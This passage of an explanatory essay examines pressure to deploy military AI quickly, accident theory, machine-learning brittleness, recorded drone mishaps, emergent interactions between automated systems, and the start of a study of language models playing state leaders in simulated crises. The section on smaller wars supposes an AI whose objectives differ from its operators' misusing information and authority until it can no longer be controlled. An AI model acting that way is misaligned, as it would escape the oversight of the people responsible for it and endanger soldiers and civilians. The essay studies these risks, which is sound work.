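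His memo still provides for learning about faults, through continuous experiments in the field with feedback from operators "within days not years". This can work well for frequent faults. But a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses, or only when an enemy is jamming the sensors, is unlikely to show up in a few days of use without enemy interference, and these are the faults that worry safety engineers most. When American start-ups sent drones to Ukraine, combat quickly revealed their problems, but by then Ukrainian soldiers were relying on the drones. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, describes them as error-prone, difficult to repair and easily defeated by fairly basic jamming.

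The 30-day rule is particularly demanding because each new model can fail in new ways. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, contrast these models with older military AI, which did one task and stayed the same after testing. They cite HalluLens, which tests how often models state falsehoods as fact. Rates on its short factual questions ranged from 27 to 85 percent. Companies have since replaced the models tested, so these figures are a poor guide to current models. Frequent replacement also makes evaluation harder for the Pentagon, because evaluators who have spent months learning how one model fails must start again with the next. In May 2026 the department increased the number of companies approved to supply frontier models to its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry found no matching increase in staff or facilities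 for evaluation.

President Trump extended the policy on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers the intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces and replaces a Biden administration memorandum. Its four pillars are adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and provide the most advanced models "without delay". Under assurance, they must ensure AI systems are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and correct it.

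Trump's memorandum ordering assurance gives the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, and it calls for a dedicated test range. Kane and Chaudhry's objection that it names no office responsible for assurance and directs no money to it is therefore a little too harsh. But the test range depends on "the availability of appropriations", and the deadline for the test methods fell in early October, almost nine months after Hegseth ordered new models to be deployed within a month. So the armed forces were told to deploy models quickly well before they had an agreed way to test them. The Pentagon had also sharply cut back its department-wide work on testing major weapons and assessing civilian harm, according to the Brennan Center.

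### The missed July deadline

Ordering projects to move faster does not always work. Hegseth gave his seven demonstration projects six months, until 9 July 2026, to show initial results with the military users who would take over the systems. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department missed this deadline and by mid-August had not commented on the projects' status.

There was public evidence of work on two of the seven projects. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that officials unveiled one of them on 25 June, a network of AI agents intended to start with military decision-making and predictive targeting. The other, Swarm Forge, was scheduled to demonstrate autonomous systems at a Florida training site from 22 to 26 June. Jamison (2026), in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*, lists the 25 companies chosen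 from a record 133 submissions. An announcement and a companies' event may not count as the demonstrations Hegseth ordered, but they make it unlikely that the projects had simply stalled.

A project may be late because somebody insisted on more testing or because its contracts and data were not ready. In the second case, its managers may skip tests to recover the lost time, so the delay alone is not evidence of caution. The department has continued to set short deadlines. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in early October, and exactly two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

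### Pressure from smaller wars

The models above concern rivals preparing for a contest. A government already at war has stronger reasons to hurry, and most governments at war are not great powers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, by Kristina Kempkey, Seán Boddy and Catherine Ge-Wang, cites figures showing 61 active armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. The paper describes several ways such wars could lead to loss of control over advanced AI.

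A government that is losing ground in a war may deploy a system it does not fully control because waiting for a better one could mean defeat. If a long war kills or exhausts its analysts and administrators, the government may let AI take over intelligence, coordination and some decisions. The AI then has more information and authority to misuse if its objectives differ from those of its operators. When several armies' systems interact in battle, observers may be unable to tell whether strange behaviour comes from a fault, an enemy or a commander's order. Switching a system off could also expose the troops who depend on it.

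Kempkey and her co-authors call this the most speculative part of their analysis and decline to quantify it. It depends on smaller states or armed groups obtaining AI capable enough to be dangerous in this way. Soldiers also have good reasons to prefer predictable weapons, and AI that assists officers without replacing them could improve oversight. Still, the argument about deployment pressure needs few assumptions beyond those of the race models. A country fighting for survival sees defeat as almost as bad as any accident, which is what high enmity means in those models. The authors also expect small wars to serve as testing grounds whose results speed up military competition elsewhere, so great powers may feel some of the same pressure.

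### Whether there is an arms race

Paul Scharre of CNAS argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition in AI is not an arms race. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, in which two or more rivals with roughly comparable capabilities increase military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation and arms races above 10 percent. The American military spent about $5 billion on AI research in 2020, or 0.7 percent of the defence budget, which was far too little to make total military spending grow that fast. Scharre added that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and that private companies develop most of it for civilian use.

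The American defence budget grew by more than 13 percent in 2026, according to the Brennan Center, and Hegseth's request for 2027 would raise it by another half. After inflation, the 2026 increase is near Wallace's threshold, and the increase requested for 2027 is far above it. But neither figure is for AI alone, and Wallace's test also requires a similar surge by a rival and evidence that each side is responding to the other. Scharre's conclusion was sound for 2021, but by 2026 it was at least open to challenge.

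The dispute matters less for safety than it first appears, because Scharre had already warned in *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019) that belief in a race could itself cause every country to rush unsafe AI into use. A commander who thinks a rival will field a system next year has the same reason to shorten testing whether the rival's AI budget is growing by 5 percent or 25 percent. Scharre therefore advised governments to stop talking about an AI arms race. Hegseth's memo uses the phrase as a reason to buy systems whose parts the department can replace quickly.

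### Whether a leader can afford caution

A country with a secure lead could use some of it for testing. The formula s = Δ/e supports this, since the winner's safety level rises with its lead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support. People played a race of at least five rounds in which they could choose an unsafe option. Players who were ahead tended to choose it less, while those who fell behind remained tempted. Players were also more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so. According to the paper, appetite for risk alone did not explain the results, and fear of falling behind was part of the cause. However, volunteers in a game may not behave as defence ministers would.

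In the model by Stafford and colleagues, the safety of a lead depends on its size and on how hostile the rivals are. The risk is often lowest when the laggard is so far behind that cutting corners would be pointless, so it waits and the leader has little to fear. A bitter rival that is only somewhat behind is much more dangerous, because cutting corners gives it a real chance of winning. The leader may then take more risks too, to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In that situation, the total risk falls if the laggard catches up. An estimate in The Cipher Brief puts the American lead over China in frontier models at two to three months. Because China is capable and distrustful, that lead looks more like the dangerous case than the safe one.

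American conduct gives little reason to think that a country with a lead in AI will become more cautious. Hegseth wrote that the armed forces already had a lead in integrating AI and told them to "build on" it by going faster. NSPM-11 promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage". Perhaps both reflect a belief that the lead is fragile, in which case a larger one might still bring more restraint. But officials who want an enduring advantage will find it hard to decide that it is large enough to give some of it up for safety.

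In Fudenberg and Koh's model, as summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, two firms can keep racing indefinitely if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. States may behave similarly, but they act on the risk they perceive. If nobody can measure the danger of military AI, as Danzig maintains, governments that see no accidents may conclude that the danger is low and keep racing until an accident happens.

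### Whether the old barriers were worth keeping

Many people who worry about haste agree that the Pentagon had rules it needed to cut. Kane and Chaudhry call the barriers it removed "long overdue for removal". Hegseth complained that forces were using AI models that were months or years old, and NSPM-11 attributes agencies' dependence on single suppliers to earlier bureaucracy. If a rule slows work and prevents no accidents, a country can drop it and move faster without becoming less safe. The race models cannot represent this because they assume that any gain in speed reduces safety.

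The old tests also offered limited protection. A 2019 RAND assessment, which Scharre quotes, found the Pentagon's testing "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". Waiving a test that cannot detect an AI system's faults gives up little protection, but a better test is still needed. Kane and Chaudhry also argue that operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped and then work around it, so the department gains nothing by buying it quickly.

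A slow bureaucracy doesn't guarantee careful work either. Scharre cites the F-35 fighter, which took 25 years to go from conception to its first operational deployment. Yet the Defense Department put it into production before its first test flight, which the department's head of acquisition later called "acquisition malpractice".

Rushed testing had worse consequences for the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Its managers planned 103 tests of a condition in which a descending rotor sinks into its own disturbed air and loses lift, but under time pressure they carried out only 33. In April 2000 the same condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the testing. The hurry came from the American budget process, so an agreement with a rival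 would not have removed it.

Safety therefore depends heavily on which requirements the Barrier Removal Board waives. Hiring engineers faster might improve safety, but skipping trials in the conditions where a weapon is most likely to fail would repeat the V-22's mistake. Hegseth gave the board the same power over hiring and testing requirements, and told it to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

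## Accidents

*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in 2016, treats accidents as a subset of failures. A system fails when it does not perform as its designers or operators intended, and many failures hurt nobody. A failure becomes an accident when it harms people the operators did not mean to harm, or harms people at the wrong time or place.

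Some harm in war resembles an accident but has a different cause. A soldier who deliberately kills civilians with a working weapon has misused it. A commander who orders a strike on an ammunition dump, expecting it to kill people nearby, has accepted that harm, lawfully or not. Sabotage is harder to tell from an accident. The US Defense Department's definition of failure, which UNIDIR uses, lists software errors alongside jamming and enemy cyberattacks. This definition is useful to an engineer who has to fix the weapon, but a count of failures based on it may include sabotage that nobody has recognised yet.

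A Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is hard to classify. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* relays a New York Times investigation. Operators launched about six small drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres behind the front line, with no radio link to call them back. The software in one of them chose its own target, probably propane tanks of a kind its developers had trained it to recognise. The drone missed and hit the wall of an apartment building, killing three people.

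Missing the target was certainly a failure, but the deaths seem closer to accepted harm, or to recklessness, than to an accident. Anyone who sends an explosive drone into a city without a way to recall it must expect that it may hit something else. Investigators could read the drone's unencrypted software, but they could not tell from it how much harm the operators were willing to accept.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

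Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and concluded that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he explained this by two properties that such systems combine:

- **Complex interaction.** Parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. One part may serve several functions, so that its failure disturbs all of them at once and hides where the trouble began.
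- **Tight coupling.** There is no slack between one step and the next, so a disturbance spreads before anyone can work out what is happening.

A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can wait a few days. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand fairly well how its parts interact. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and UNIDIR expects autonomous weapons to be both as well. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, though they may still be rare.

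His theory gives little reason to expect the usual remedies to work. An extra safety device adds another part that can interact with the others. Complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, whereas tightly coupled ones need everybody to follow a central plan without delay, and an organisation can't easily do both.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, were more hopeful. They studied air traffic control, power companies and the flight decks of American aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets in a small space with remarkably few disasters. These "high-reliability organisations" had leaders who put safety first, backups for important people and equipment, constant training, and junior staff with the authority to stop an operation. The organisations also learned from small errors before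 those errors grew into large ones.

Both schools can cite a more recent accident involving a carrier. Shortly before midnight Greenwich time on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 fighter from the carrier Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. The ship's crew, not an autonomous weapon, decided to fire. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the data link that shares aircraft positions between ships had been dropping out for days. The equipment that tells friend from foe had several faults, including out-of-date signals and missing displays. The returning jets therefore appeared as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship missiles, as The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports.

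Several modest faults combined within minutes, as Perrow would have predicted. But Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the investigators judged the shootdown entirely avoidable and described a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The U.S. Navy cited too little joint training between the cruiser and the carrier group, and a lack of "forceful backup", its term for sailors challenging a mistake in time. The Berkeley researchers thought such training and backup essential.

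Both theories can explain almost any accident, so the political scientist Scott Sagan looked for a case in which they made different predictions. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he chose American nuclear forces during the Cold War, which had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. He reasoned that if high reliability was possible anywhere, it should be there, because leaders cared intensely about safety, paid for many layers of backup and commanded highly disciplined people.

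The archives contained a long series of near misses. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm at bases across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was miswired and gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the crisis, so they believed war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway.

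Sagan also found backups that created new dangers. The Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that the crew could report whether a loss of contact with the radar meant a Soviet attack. In January 1968 the bomber on this mission caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the radar, or if a bomb had exploded, commanders in the United States would have seen much the same signs as in a real attack.

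Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this history better, and that luck had played a part in the good outcome. A defender of high reliability theory can answer that somebody or something stopped each of these events, which is what safeguards are for. Sagan's strongest evidence against high reliability theory is that officers who feared blame, and commands that guarded their secrets, often reported errors late or explained them away. A military that does this can repeat a near miss many times without correcting its cause.

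### Castle Bravo and Goldsboro

On 1 March 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, the largest explosion the United States has ever produced. The designers counted on the lithium-6 in the bomb's fuel to produce tritium, which fuses and releases energy. They assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium, would do almost nothing, but very fast neutrons caused it to produce tritium too. Fallout drifted over inhabited islands and over a Japanese fishing boat that was outside the announced danger zone. All 23 of its crew developed radiation sickness, and one died that September.

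Castle Bravo does not fit Perrow's theory well because no part of the bomb broke. The designers all made the same mistaken assumption about the physics, and a second team checking their calculations with that assumption would have reached the same answer.

In the Goldsboro accident of 24 January 1961, a B-52 broke up over North Carolina after a fuel leak. Three of its eight crew died, and two hydrogen bombs of nearly 4 megatons each fell out. One came down by parachute after going through most of the steps it would have followed over a Soviet target. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the accident in a 1969 memo that the government released in 2013. He wrote that one of the bomb's four safety devices was no use in the air and that the break-up and fall had defeated two more, which left only a low-voltage switch. Jones thought it credible that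 a short circuit as the aircraft broke up could have armed the bomb despite the switch.

The failure probabilities of backups can be multiplied together only if the backups fail independently. Suppose each of four devices fails in one crash out of 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, all four fail together in one crash out of a trillion. If the aircraft breaking apart can disable all four, the chance of a joint failure is roughly the chance of that kind of break-up, which is far higher. American laboratories later adopted stricter design standards, but planners still wrongly assume independence when they count safeguards without asking what could disable them all at once.

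### What machine learning adds

A trained model has no reliable rule for inputs unlike the examples it learned from. A program that sorts vehicles into ten types usually divides its confidence among those ten, whatever the camera sees, so it might call a snow-covered tractor a tank with 95 percent confidence. It can also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. If most of the training pictures of missile launchers came from one desert, the program may have learned to recognise the sand rather than the launchers. Developers can add a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but they have to tune it on examples too.

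An autonomous system may do better than people in normal conditions and then fail badly outside them, because it cannot step back from its instructions and use common sense. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, calls this brittleness. Mistakes that no person would make are also a practical problem for officers, who have learned over their careers where tired or frightened people go wrong but have no such instincts about software.

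A gunner's mistake endangers the people near one gun, but a flaw in a model may affect every weapon that runs it. Scharre warns of "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side. He measures a system's damage potential by how hazardous its task is and how long it can keep failing before somebody corrects it. In his most extreme case, a weapon keeps firing at the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

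For some tasks, the right training data does not exist. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a program for detecting nuclear attacks would have to learn from simulated ones because there are no records of real missile barrages. The simulations would reflect their designers' beliefs about what an attack would look like. As with lithium-7, tests based on the same mistaken belief would not reveal the error.

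Enemies deliberately create situations that a system was not trained to handle. Scharre's later book, *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), describes a trial in which engineers spent six days teaching a robot to detect approaching people, using a squad of US Marines as examples. On the seventh day, the Marines tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot detected none of them, because it had learned what walking people look like. The engineers could have added somersaults to the training data, but an opponent would then have tried something else.

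The largest models of 2026 handle unusual scenes much better than the software of ten years ago, but weapons often cannot carry them. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia had a small computer of a type that starts at $249, and Hindustan Times describes Russia's approach as using narrow software that recognises a single class of object. A cheap weapon of this kind may be as brittle as the systems Scharre wrote about in 2016.

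### Why nobody knows the accident rate

Danzig's claim that nobody can estimate these risks has a simple statistical basis. Suppose that a weapon fails with probability p each time it is used, and that each use is independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record is the one that would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time:

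(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A perfect record supports the following upper bounds with 95 percent confidence:

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 100,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 1 in 10 | 10,000 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |

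Even the last row leaves considerable risk. An armed force that uses a weapon 100,000 times, with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000, has a 63 percent chance of at least one failure. This illustrates Scharre's point that failures in complex systems may be unlikely but become inevitable over a long enough period.

The crash of an American combat drone illustrates how much less is known about the reliability of a new system than of a mature one. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet that General Atomics is developing to fly alongside crewed fighters, crashed shortly after take-off. Its new autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company's president told Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, that its standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties and the new one about 43. If the standard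 autopilot never failed in those 700,000 sorties, they would support an upper bound of about 1 in 233,000 on its failure rate. One crash in 43 flights is consistent with a rate between about 1 in 1,700 and 1 in 8. Engineers have since repaired the software, so the 43 flights tested an earlier version.

The same thing happens whenever a military replaces a model, and under Hegseth's 30-day rule, testers would have to run 10,000 trials a day to complete 300,000 in time. They could do that with a program that labels photographs, but not with live missile firings. Simulation can supply enough trials, but the rule of three holds only if the trials represent real use. In war the failure rate may not be stable, because the enemy switches to a tactic that works as soon as he discovers it.

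Civil aviation regulators ask that catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer tests for that long, so engineers estimate the rate by analysis. They combine the known failure rates of parts such as pumps and sensors, and show that the backups are independent. Engineers cannot analyze a trained model this way because it has no internal components with known failure rates to combine.

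### Recorded mishaps in 2025 and 2026

Public knowledge of failures in military autonomous systems comes mostly from journalists and mostly concerns American equipment in tests. During a US Navy trial off California in July 2025, an autonomous boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second boat rammed it, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water (The Japan Times, 2025). Weeks earlier, another autonomous vessel had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it, capsizing the support boat and throwing the boat's captain into the sea. He survived and declined medical attention.

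A person with direct knowledge attributed both events to software failures and human error, according to a Reuters report in TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*. Communication had broken down between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. This explanation is plausible but rests on one unnamed source, and the Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. The Pentagon paused a nearly $20 million contract with one of the software suppliers.

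The Navy kept using the boats. *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a boat of the same type as one in the collision carried an explosive charge into a decommissioned warship during a Pacific exercise and worked as designed. This is good evidence that the design can work, but the collision and the hit are not much help in estimating how often it will.

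The YFQ-42A crash has a clearer public explanation. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) acknowledges that the aircraft was a total loss, reports no injuries and names the cause. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, told Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* that the episode vindicated the Air Force's decision to accept risk in testing to avoid it in operations. It is indeed far better to lose an uncrewed prototype over a desert than to discover the fault beside a crewed fighter, but the argument depends on what happens after the crash. Flights resumed on 21 May, and the Air Force ordered the aircraft into production on 17 June.

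Shield AI, an American company, has had accidents with its V-BAT drone, which is already in service. Reuters' *Drone crashes and severed fingers at a Silicon Valley startup* (2026) found that crashes in testing or training had destroyed more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BATs in the company's own fleet within 18 months. On 12 May 2026, a year after the company had announced safety changes following a similar injury, a V-BAT propeller severed two fingers of a Romanian naval official. The company blamed a breach of safety procedures. In another test, two employees had to steer their light aircraft away from a V-BAT that had failed to detect it.

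Shield AI says its customers have had only 10 operational mishaps since early 2025 and that the drone has flown 18,000 hours since 2019. Nobody can calculate an accident rate from these figures because the crashes, the customers' mishaps and the flight hours cover different aircraft and different periods. A former product manager alleges that the company falsified or removed data in its internal mishap reports. Shield AI says his claims lack merit. If he is right, buyers could not have calculated the rate even with every report, and Sagan's worry about organisations that hide errors would apply to suppliers as well as armed forces.

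Anduril, another American weapons start-up, disputes press coverage of its failures. dev.ua's *Miltech startup Anduril's autonomous weapon fails in combat testing*, a second-hand account of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that more than a dozen of the company's drone boats malfunctioned in a Navy exercise in May 2025 and that a test of its anti-drone system that August started a 22-acre fire. Reuters' *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* adds two crashes in November tests, one of them a nosedive of 8,000 feet. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company complained of stories built on "a small handful of alleged setbacks". Without the number of successful tests, readers cannot tell how unusual these failures are.

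Journalists are more likely to hear about one boat leaping over another than about a wrong address in a target list. They also learn far less about Russian and Chinese tests than about American ones. The recorded mishaps therefore show that these systems fail in several ways, some dangerous to bystanders, but they are no basis for comparing countries or companies.

### Whether AI could make war safer

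People cause accidents too, so a fair judgement of military AI has to compare it with the people it would assist or replace. Lewis (2018) makes this case in *AI and Autonomy in War*, a report for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. He found that many common fears about AI in war either assumed technology that did not exist or ignored the planning and review around each use of force. He judged the risk that the feared scenarios would cause civilian deaths or fratricide to be low. He also urged states to look for ways AI could improve the conduct of war. Software can watch continuously, combine more sources than a person can and flag anything unusual. Such software aboard the Gettysburg might have flagged that the supposed missiles were following the path of jets returning to their carrier.

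Lewis warned that militaries tend to develop a capability and neglect what is needed to make it safe, and that AI could make targeting decisions more opaque. His example of misplaced caution was the oil company BP, whose chief executive required lids on coffee cups three years before the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded.

Horowitz adds that militaries can trust machines too little as well as too much. Early in a technology's life, in what he calls a hype period, people overestimate how well it works and stop looking for its errors. Later they may underestimate it, creating a "trust gap" in which a force that refuses the technology continues to have accidents it could have prevented. The aim is to calibrate trust to match performance. Crews can calibrate their trust for everyday errors within a few hundred uses, but for rare faults they have little to go on except the supplier's assurances and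 the most recently reported crash.

A machine may therefore reduce common errors and still increase total harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an armed force makes 10,000 decisions a year about whether to fire. People get 1 in 1,000 wrong and the machine 1 in 5,000, so the machine prevents 8 wrongful attacks a year. But all copies of the machine share a hidden fault that, in a bad year, would cause 1,000 wrongful attacks before anyone stopped it. The machine is safer only if the chance of the fault appearing in a given year is below 0.8 percent. To show this by experience alone, the force would need about 375 representative years without such a failure.

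## Emergent effects among interacting systems

An emergent effect comes from the interaction of systems, so it can do harm even when each system works as its designers intended. Investigators can identify such an effect by testing each system separately on the inputs it received at the time and comparing its outputs with its specification. If every output was correct but the combined result was harmful, there is no faulty system to repair.

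Analysts at Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory that does defence research, applied this idea to nuclear deterrence. They distinguish complicated systems, which may have many parts but respond predictably, from complex ones, which occasionally react in ways that nothing in the inputs would suggest. In their view, the whole system produces deterrence, so deterrence can fail even when no component has obviously failed. They base this partly on the errors and incidents of the Cuban missile crisis. If they are right, a military could test every radar, missile and radio link, find no faults, and still not know whether the whole system was safe.

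### Counting the interactions

With n systems, each can interact with n − 1 others. Multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

n(n − 1)/2

Going from 10 systems to 100 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 4,950, a factor of 110. Most of those pairs never matter because the two systems, such as a payroll program and a torpedo, have little to do with each other. But an effect can also require three systems at once, and 100 systems form 161,700 groups of three.

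Rivalry makes the problem worse. Suppose two opposing armed forces have 50 systems each. Each force could in principle test the 1,225 pairs among its own systems. In peacetime, nobody can test the 2,500 pairs made up of one system from each side, because neither force will lend its weapons to the other. If a third country acquires 50 systems of its own, the number of untestable pairs rises to 7,500. This is one reason Danzig, in his summary for CNAS, connects proliferation with growth in "the number and complexity of interactions".

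### The $23 million book

In the spring of 2011, Amazon listed two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology, for more than a million dollars each. In AI Incident Database's *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), the biologist Michael Eisen recounts how he followed the prices and worked out the cause.

Both sellers had left their prices to software. Once a day, the program of a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, presumably to offer the cheapest copy. Some hours later, the program of the other seller, bordeebook, set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and wanted a margin in case it had to buy profnath's copy to fill an order. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by

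0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

which is a rise of about 27 percent. The lower price on the first day was $1,730,045.91. Two rounds of these rules turn that into a higher price of about $3,536,674, within $2 of what Eisen saw at the end of the next day. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Then somebody apparently noticed, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97. From there, the same rules would have taken about 51 rounds, or seven weeks, to reach the peak again.

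Neither rule looks dangerous alone. Bordeebook's program raises its price once and stops if its rival's price is fixed, so a test with a fixed price would have found nothing wrong. But when the two programs respond to each other, prices climb without limit if the product of their multipliers is above 1. If profnath had undercut its rival by 25 percent, the product would have been about 0.95 and both prices would have fallen.

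A maximum price in either seller's program would have stopped the climb, so one side can sometimes end a spiral by itself. Leaving out the maximum could be called an ordinary design mistake, but to see the need for one, a seller had to imagine a rival program that reacted to the seller's own.

### From flash crashes to flash war

Trading software can create the same kind of loop much faster. A program that sells when prices fall pushes them down further, which may cause the next program to sell. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), Paul Scharre took such crashes as a warning of a "flash war", in which autonomous weapons react to each other and accidents cause a conflict to escalate out of control. Chinese military academics have speculated about a "battlefield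 singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions.

The booksellers' arithmetic also applies to military systems. Suppose that one country's systems answer any attack with equal force, while the other's answer with 27 percent more to deter further attacks. Both rules are defensible, and many officers would approve either. Yet after ten exchanges, the force in use is about 11 times what it was at the start. Ministers would have more than a week to intervene before that point if each exchange took a day, but only about ten seconds if each took a second.

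Few weapons can keep up that pace. Ships need time to sail, launchers need time to reload, and each missile can be fired only once. These limits give people time to think. A flash war is therefore most plausible in operations carried out mostly by software, such as cyberattack, jamming and air defence, and less plausible between armoured divisions.

Stock markets limit the damage with circuit breakers, rules that halt trading in a share when its price moves too quickly. These work because exchanges can see the prices and stop trading for everyone who uses them, and a short pause does most traders little harm. Exchanges can also cancel trades that make no sense. In a war, nobody has the authority to halt both sides, each side hides the rules its systems follow, and a missile strike cannot be undone. The side that pauses first may lose ships to the one that does not, and an enemy who learns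 what triggers the pause can provoke it just before attacking.

A military can still limit its own systems, for example by requiring an officer's approval above a certain level of force. The limit puts it at a disadvantage unless its rival agrees to a similar one.

Fast conventional fighting could also make nuclear weapons more dangerous. As Michael Horowitz explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, governments may fear losing too quickly to make a reasoned decision about nuclear use, which gives them a motive to decide in advance. He adds, as reassurance, that modern militaries test their systems strictly and that the American armed forces have adopted AI more slowly because it is hard to validate. This is less reassuring given that Hegseth treats testing as a "blocker".

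### The mobilisation plans of 1914

Danzig uses the outbreak of the First World War as a historical example. The army that mobilised first would have its troops in place before the enemy was ready, so each general staff had good reason to plan for rapid mobilisation. When every staff did so, a government that mobilised as a precaution left its neighbours less time to wait and see.

Breaking Defense recounts that the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight only Russia and leave France out of the war. His generals refused, because the mobilisation plan was so interwoven that changing it at short notice would have thrown the army into chaos. The Kaiser therefore no longer had the option of a smaller war, even though he still had full authority over his generals.

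In *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, the historian Francis Gavin notes that later scholarship has challenged the older view of the First World War as an inadvertent war driven by miscalculation and strict mobilisation schedules. He still thinks that comparing the railways of 1914 with today's cyber weapons may help governments manage a crisis. If leaders in 1914 wanted war, or at least accepted it, the mobilisation plans did not cause it. But the plans could still have narrowed the choices of anyone who wanted to stop halfway, which is all that Danzig's argument requires.

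Cyber weapons can create a similar pressure to strike first. Their builders tailor them to specific flaws in a target, and Breaking Defense points out that an attacker may have to use such a weapon or lose it once the enemy starts repairing those flaws. A country that hurriedly updates its computers during a crisis, purely to protect itself, could bring on the attack it fears. AI might help with the Kaiser's problem by reworking a complicated plan within hours, but there may be no commander who fully understands a plan that only software can rework.

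### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can't rerun a real crisis to see how often it gets out of control, so they have had language models (AI models trained to produce text) play the leaders of states in simulations.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) created eight imaginary nations and put the same model in charge of all of them. They did this with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Each simulation lasted 14 turns, each representing a day. On each turn, a nation wrote down its private reasoning and chose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. A separate model then described the consequences. The researchers did not tell the models that they were in a simulation. Some runs began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others began with no conflict.

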